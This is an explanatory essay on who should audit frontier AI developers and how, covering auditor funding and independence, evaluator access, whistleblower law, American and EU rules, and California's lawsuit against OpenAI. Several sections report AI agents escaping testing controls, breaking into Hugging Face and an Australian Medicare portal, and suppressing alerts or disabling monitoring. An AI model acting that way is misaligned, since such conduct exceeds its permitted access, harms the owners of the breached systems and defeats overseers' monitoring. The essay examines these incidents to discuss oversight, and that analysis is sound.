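The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 factories, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They left 240 factories under the old system and gave the other 233 randomly assigned auditors, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians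 repeated some of the measurements to check them, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The true figure, based on the repeat measurements, was 59%. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit, and the factories they audited later polluted less.

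The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements. A factory chimney is also easier to measure twice than an AI company's security. But a regulator could have a second team repeat some of an AI auditor's tests, and auditors who expected this would have more reason to be careful.

### Where the money could come from

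In the simplest arrangement, the developer pays the auditor. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty supplies some of the embedded assessors. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the importance and urgency of the work and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. Accenture can easily do without the assessment fee, but like Andersen, it has other business with the client to protect.

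An auditor funded by charitable donations doesn't need a fee from the company it audits. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, though the companies give it free use of their models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands and have raised tens of billions of dollars.

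Donors can also have interests of their own. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brundage's think tank, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), had raised $7.5 million by January. Its donors include an AI insurance company and current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. No donor supplies most of its money, which limits what any one of them can demand.

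Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to which each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them, so an assessor would not lose a fee for writing a harsh report on a developer. They want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund. A voluntary fund would still depend on the companies as a group, which could contribute less if they disliked the results. A levy required by law would remove that threat.

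A regulator could also assign the auditors, as in Gujarat. The think tank Fathom has proposed a weaker measure, in which the government licenses "independent verification organisations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The proposal is part of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 with drafting help from Fathom. OpenAI has told one of the sponsors that it supports the provision. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could start "rubber-stamping" to keep their clients. But if each developer can choose among the licensed organisations, a lenient one could still win the most business. Governments could prevent this by assigning the auditors themselves.

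Insurers are the remaining possibility. An insurer that will pay for an accident has reason to want an honest inspection, and it can charge more to a company that refuses one. Koivula and Tlaie point to Germany, where a fatal boiler explosion in 1865 led more than 20 businessmen to found an association that inspected and insured boilers. They concede that AI is harder to insure, because one failure could cause losses around the world, and they want clearer liability laws. Insurers would also care mainly about losses they might have to cover. A carrier's outage could produce large claims against Larkfield, but if Larkfield secretly read people's messages, few victims would know they had a claim.

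None of these arrangements would secure enough time or access by itself. OpenAI and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed that SecureBio would have five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before release, but it received four. Under a standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and he wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. He is right that independent funding doesn't solve this problem, since a company can turn away an auditor just as easily when someone else is paying.

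### Shares and careers

Developers often pay staff partly in shares, which former employees may be unable to sell for years. A former Larkfield engineer who joined an audit firm might therefore lose money by reporting a serious fault. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. An audit firm could apply this rule by keeping anyone with shares in a developer off that developer's audit.

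Auditors' careers are harder to separate from developers. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, partly because she wanted a neutral organisation to develop evaluations. Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI before starting AVERI. People also leave auditing for developers, which make generous offers to the few people able to audit them. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with developers' staff.

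A strict ban on these ties would exclude many of the people who know how to look for a hidden fault. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety specialist, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed. A waiting period before auditors can join a company they have just assessed would exclude fewer of them. Similarly, Sarbanes-Oxley bars an accounting firm from auditing a public company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm in the previous year. Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate between developers, as auditors of listed British companies must. Rotation would limit friendships but also discard knowledge of the company, a serious loss when a new team needs months to learn its systems.

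### The right to publish

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over whole reports.

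One idea under discussion was for company staff to watch evaluators at work, to stop them from carrying secrets to rivals. This could protect trade secrets, but an employee who wanted to report a problem to the evaluators would have to do so in front of a colleague.

On 15 October Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

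Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and evaluators on the lowest level, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review, which gives SecureBio a reason to please the company.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who will talk to them. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in.

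The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that a new technique made Astra more powerful but its reasoning less visible. While looking for the source of the leak, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of METR's investigators. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

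OpenAI said the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces its statement that the breach went beyond what the researchers described and that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

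Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, but said that OpenAI had authorised the conversation and that he had removed company secrets first.

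Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny giving confidential information to outsiders.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both sides could be partly right, because a company might dismiss someone for using an unapproved channel when the person at the other end was an evaluator. Either way, colleagues may conclude that talking to evaluators is dangerous, and Korbak said some already had. In an open letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would help honest employees whichever account is true. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz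 treats the request as an early test of the company.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman in a letter to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They included 11 sets of questions, some about what the three had shared and with whom, and requested answers by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The letter had no legal force, unlike a committee's subpoena.

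The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to drop METR, but it later chose METR as one of its embedded assessors. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, but Apollo's terms for talking to employees offer little to someone who wants to speak in private.

### What whistleblower law protects

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, has protected whistleblowing by employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The law protects a report if the employee reasonably believes that the company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger because of a "catastrophic risk". The company may not punish employees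 for reporting or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

An employee who sues must first show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons without the report.

SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include METR or journalists. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak only because of what he told METR, the law would probably not help him. He would have a better case if he could show that OpenAI punished him for telling his managers that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models, which he believes was the real reason. He would still have to show that he reasonably believed there was a danger of the kind the law describes.

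A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in a listed way, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. If Larkfield's managers used their model to read a rival's messages, a worried employee might struggle to show that this met the definition. A network engineer who learned of the model by chance might not be a covered employee. Other California law protects employees who report suspected crimes to the authorities, but having a dangerous discovery is not in itself a crime.

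The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, is broader. It would protect contractors as well as employees, and would cover reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An employee could report to federal officials, members of Congress or a manager. Someone who lost their job for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. But the bill ordinarily wouldn't cover a report to a private evaluator either.

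The European Union's whistleblowing directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act, goes further in one respect by sometimes allowing people to go public. They can do so, for instance, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a breach presents an imminent danger to the public.

These laws mainly protect people who work for the developer. Outside auditors need protection too, because a company can punish them by ending their access. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

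### Who receives the report

An auditor's findings also need to reach someone who can act on them. According to the House members' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to be fast for models to ship on time. An auditor who reported only to those executives might have received the same answer.

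OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could receive such a warning. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, under the control of a non-profit foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, did not oppose the change after OpenAI made several commitments. These included that the company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security issues, and that the foundation would keep the committee. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) is about the committee's chair, Zico Kolter.

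The committee can demand information about safety practices and require the company to reduce a risk, even by stopping a model's release. It is less clear whether the committee could stop staff from using a model that OpenAI never planned to release. Kolter can observe meetings of the company's board but is not a member of it. When the arrangement began, every other member of the foundation's board, including Altman, also sat on the company's board.

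The attorneys general can't choose an auditor or approve a model. They can demand information from the foundation, and could take OpenAI to court if it broke its undertakings. OpenAI also promised to tell them before making significant changes to its governance. These powers help keep the committee in existence but are too slow to deal with a model that staff are already running.

Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company themselves. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, and Anthropic must notify them before certain major decisions. The trust can't order Anthropic to lock a model away, but it can replace directors who refuse to do so. A large enough majority of shareholders can weaken the trust by changing its powers without the trustees' consent.

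Larkfield's board has only the managers' word about the new model. Without any new law, the board could hire an auditor itself and have the findings sent directly to its independent directors.

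## What does the law already require, and who enforces it?

No American AI law now in force requires Larkfield's directors to hire an auditor, though they could choose to. The existing laws mostly require a developer to publish its safety plans, report serious accidents to officials and avoid misleading the public about either. These laws depend on the company describing itself accurately, and officials usually act only after something has gone wrong.

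### Which developers the laws cover

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the model's weights times the tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. A model that uses all of its trillion weights on each of 20 trillion tokens would need

6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶

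operations, which puts it just over the line.

A developer that also earned more than $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates, must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights from theft and manages the dangers of its internal use of models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send a summary of its assessments of internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

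Suppose that Larkfield's new model is just over the computing threshold and that the company earned $400 million last year. It has not released the model, so it does not have to publish a report, and it is too small to be required to send the state a summary of internal use.

With $600 million in revenue, Larkfield would have to assess how its staff use the model, but it could argue that the encryption discovery falls outside the assessment. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk sets high thresholds for casualties and damage, and it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If Larkfield's engineers used the discovery to read messages, they would be supervising the work themselves.

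New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended the act after passing it so that it closely follows California's law, but it gives developers less time to report incidents. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will oversee compliance.

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", so its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies.

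| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
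| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Not required, but the code usually expects outside evaluators |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe. In California, a single penalty is at most $1 million, less than half an hour of that developer's revenue.

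The European Commission also has stronger inspection powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers meet all three parts of the definition of oversight, but the Act largely exempts research and testing on models that have not reached the market. Larkfield sells its agents to American carriers and has not released its new model to anyone, so the Commission would have little authority over it.

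### Where the law requires an outsider

Illinois has gone further than California or New York with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits from 2028. An early draft of California's SB 53 also required yearly audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed them before passing the law. If Larkfield replaces the model behind its agents every three weeks, it will use about 17 versions between audits, so an annual audit would have to concentrate on how the company approves updates.

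Two other Californian bills, both introduced in 2025, are about auditors. SB 813, which Fathom supported, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification was voluntary in the original bill, but developers had a strong incentive to seek it because it gave them a defence if someone sued over injury or damage their model had caused. As with Fathom's federal proposal, developers could favour a lenient certifier, and an injured person might then find it harder to win compensation because of the certifier's mistake. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, which would help companies choose an auditor but not require them to hire one.

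The EU already requires annual independent audits of some companies through which people get information. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess whether their services, including their recommendation systems, endanger elections or public debate. They choose and pay the auditors who check their compliance, so the conflicts of interest that troubled financial auditing could arise here too. But the European Commission can also investigate these companies itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted access to public data.

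### Phone networks and critical infrastructure

The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 doesn't mention communications or any other critical infrastructure. SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, did mention attacks on critical infrastructure. Under SB 53, an agent that brought down a state's phone network would meet the definition only if the failure caused enough deaths, injuries or property damage and happened in one of the ways the law lists. A faulty update that disconnected every phone for a day might meet neither condition.

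The EU's law requires developers to report serious incidents, including any "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The code of practice allows only two days for a first report of such a disruption. The word "irreversible" weakens this duty. AT&T's engineers ended the 2024 outage the same day, so a similar failure caused by an AI agent might not have to be reported unless it also killed or seriously harmed someone, for example because an emergency call failed.

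The EU also treats AI systems as "high-risk" if they are used as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, which includes public phone networks. The duties for these systems, which include keeping logs and allowing for human oversight, start in December 2027 after a delay agreed in 2026. An agent that shuts down overheating equipment might qualify as a safety component, but Larkfield's agents might not, because they mainly reroute traffic.

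The code of practice comes closest to covering influence over the public. It lists harmful manipulation among the four systemic risks that every signatory must assess, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This includes using persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs of large populations. A developer that secretly trained its assistant to favour one side in a war would struggle to reconcile that with a promise to assess this risk honestly.

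### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that goes beyond SB 53 by including an outside auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and for intrusions into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any faults.

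The first layer begins during training, so a signatory should be monitoring unreleased models too. Its stated subjects are cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking, but not political influence. A discovery about encryption plausibly belongs under cybersecurity, though a company could argue that a mathematical discovery isn't an attack.

Business Standard notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The accord also doesn't settle how much an auditor may see, who outside the company receives the findings, or what happens to a company that ignores them. The signatories promised to meet and develop standards. They also agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*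 (2026).

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists some dates that officials and the companies agreed to on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

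The companies may hire their auditors a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The auditors could usefully spend January commenting on the drafts, but they would then be judging rules they had helped to write. Each company would also still be setting its own minimum, so a strict company could fail its audit while a lax one passed.

### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce a promise?

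The accord has no penalties, but a company that lies about keeping it might violate Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 and treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC has no power over phone companies when they carry traffic for the public as common carriers, but this exception doesn't protect Larkfield.

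The FTC has acted against a communications company for false claims about encryption. Zoom told customers that its video meetings were end-to-end encrypted, meaning that only the participants hold the keys, but it kept keys that could have given it access to meetings. A 2020 settlement with the FTC required Zoom to set up a security programme and have an independent assessor review it every two years. Zoom paid no fine, because the FTC usually can't impose one for a first deception. The FTC can seek a fine when a company breaks a settlement. Twitter, which had settled with the FTC over its security in 2011, paid $150 million in 2022 for using phone numbers collected for security to target advertisements.

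The same sequence could make part of the accord binding. If a signatory announced in February that an auditor had confirmed its controls, when no such audit had taken place, the FTC would have a fairly strong case, because customers who let the company's agents into their networks would have good reason to care about the false statement. The FTC could then seek an order requiring real audits, with fines for violations.

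A missed deadline would make a much weaker case, because a company that promised to "aim" for a January meeting can say that it tried. A company that wrote undemanding standards could truthfully say it met them. Larkfield could also avoid liability for deception by saying very little, since Section 5 imposes no general duty to publish what its models can do. The FTC can call a practice unfair even if nobody lied, but it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

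The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and answer questions, so it can find out more than the public knows. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Any decision to act on what it learns would be partly political. Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025, and the accord is his initiative, so the commission might hesitate to take a signatory to court over it.

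### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI and the foundation that controls it on 16 November 2026, four months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. His office had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

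The two claims in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* come from general laws that long predate AI. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it was removing safeguards and missing signs that agents had escaped. The second claim is public nuisance, a doctrine that lets officials act against conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river. California argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

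According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not separately confirmed intrusions. Some may have been trivial, but outsiders can't tell because, California says, OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

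California describes OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas as a "smattering" of public information and blog posts, along with redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single OpenAI out for a problem every major developer had identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he added that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions.

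Pusateri is right that the problem is wider than OpenAI, since Anthropic and Meta have also admitted that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. But that is a better reason to investigate those companies too than to drop this case. Much of the case will depend on what OpenAI promised. The allegation that it misled the public could succeed even if no developer yet knows how to contain such agents, because a company that can't control its models can still tell the public that it can't.

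California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits it made from the alleged misconduct. It also asks for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both the company and its foundation, the penalties would come to

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.

A court could instead count each misleading statement to customers, which would produce a far larger sum. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson in a case about pelvic mesh implants. The penalties, under this law and a related one on false advertising, came to $1,250 for each misleading communication.

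An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than either sum. A court could base such an order on public nuisance law, but that law is unsettled. Californian courts used it to make three companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, but a Californian trial judge rejected a similar claim against makers of opioid painkillers in 2021. A judge may well decide that unsafe testing threatens the public and still hesitate to design a laboratory's safeguards. No court has yet ruled on any of California's allegations.

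The suit also shows how little an attorney general can learn without a company's help. SB 53 gives Bonta no inspectors and no right to enter a laboratory. He had to ask for records, argue about what the company provided, and then go to court, where disclosure may take many more months. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR told Congress many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. Judging whether that monitoring is adequate requires experts as well as documents.

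### The Medicare portal

In one of the intrusions connected with OpenAI's testing, the company's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, IBTimes UK reports. The sites included a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government wasn't told for months, and until then officials couldn't fix the security flaw, look for other damage or warn anyone whose records might be involved.

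SB 53 would probably not have required a prompt report even if the break-in had happened in Sacramento. A developer that loses control of a model must report it only if someone dies or is injured. Reading health records is a serious invasion of privacy, but it doesn't physically injure anyone. A separate category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but its thresholds are high, and most breaches cost far less than $1 billion.

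Another reporting requirement could cover some of OpenAI's other incidents. A developer must report a model that deceives it to evade its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That sounds close to the definition, but the company is the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased.

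Any report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty under SB 53 to tell a foreign government or the victim. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary that anonymizes and combines the details.

Ordinary data breach laws have a different weakness, which is that they generally require the organisation holding the data to give notice, assuming it will discover the theft first. Australia's law and the 2022 American law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies both do this. When an AI agent breaks in during a test, the developer may have a complete record of the attack while the victim has noticed nothing. If one of Larkfield's agents copied call records from a carrier that wasn't a customer, Larkfield might be the only company that knew.

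Lawmakers could fix this with a short rule requiring any developer whose model enters a system without permission to notify the system's owner within a day or two of finding out, and to send a copy of the notice to a national cybersecurity agency. The rule shouldn't depend on deaths or financial losses, because neither is known at that stage. If it covered every unexpected page visit, developers could reasonably object that it would produce hundreds of reports about harmless contacts with websites. Limiting it to systems that require a password or hold non-public data would prevent most of those reports.

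### One federal law or many

The strongest American proposal so far, the Great American AI Act, would also weaken the states' power to regulate AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the 269-page draft in June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes its main terms. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Developers could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation, so a company that ignored one duty for three months could owe about $90 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

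In return, the draft would pre-empt (override) state laws on how developers build models. The pre-emption and the audit and disclosure duties would all expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. States could still regulate how people use AI.

The sponsors later divided the draft into 11 bills. The audits of frontier developers are in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July and which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. None of the 11 had reached the House floor by September. That month, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces could be recombined for a vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters under the bill.

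Congress has refused to override state AI laws before. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That November, supporters tried to add a ban to the annual defence bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general objected in a letter, described in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), and Congress left the ban out. In December, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia resisted, and by June the effort had stalled.

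Supporters of a single federal law say that conflicting state rules will slow American companies down. Representative Erin Houchin warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. So far the differences are small, because New York copied most of California's definitions. A better argument for a federal law on communications is that phone networks cross state borders and a weakness in encryption affects every state at once. The officials who most need to know about such a weakness may have to handle classified information, which a state emergency office is poorly placed to do. A federal auditor's report could also go straight to the agencies that can warn the carriers.

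Opponents point to Congress's record. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that states had been a "backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled. Recent events support him. California passed its frontier safety law, SB 53, in 2025 and sued OpenAI over its escaped agents in 2026, while none of the House bills had reached the floor by September 2026. At least eight other states had sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to its chatbot. The ten-year ban would probably have prevented SB 53 if Congress had imposed it in 2025.

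The draft would leave general consumer protection laws in place, so California's suit might survive it. But OpenAI could argue that the state was using those laws to regulate how the company trains and tests models, which the draft reserves for Congress. Judges would then have to decide whether the suit was a consumer protection case or an attempt to regulate AI development.

Congress could make the six-monthly audits a national minimum and let states add to them. A Senate draft by Marsha Blackburn, which Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* compares with the House version, would override state laws only where they conflict with it. Developers would face more than one set of rules, as carriers and banks already do. If Congress will pass audits only with a broader override of state law, the bargain could still be worth accepting to oversee a company like Larkfield, which no state now requires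 to open its laboratory. It would be a bad bargain if the override took effect before the auditors had their licences.

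## Should a security agency test models before release?

While Congress debates private auditors, the White House has set up a voluntary review for developers. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the NSA the leading role. The agency breaks into foreign communications and protects the American government's most sensitive networks, so it knows far more than a private auditor about how a model might attack a phone system, but it does most of its work in secret.

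### What the order provides

Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft of the order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned that morning, reportedly worried that a voluntary review could become a licensing system (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). The draft gave the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release. The signed order allows 30, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR.

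Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework. The benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score models, measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and a model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, but must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA. NIST, the civilian standards body, has a say in designing the system, but the director does not have to consult it when deciding which models qualify.

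"Determination" could mean setting the threshold or deciding that a particular model has passed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that one official then writes and applies the standard, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so they can find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. A large phone carrier would be an obvious candidate.

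The legal site Just Security points out that partners get access before the public and may keep that privileged access indefinitely, so many news reports were wrong to describe the 30 days as a wait before public release. If developers went along with this arrangement, the government could have lasting influence over who gets the best models.

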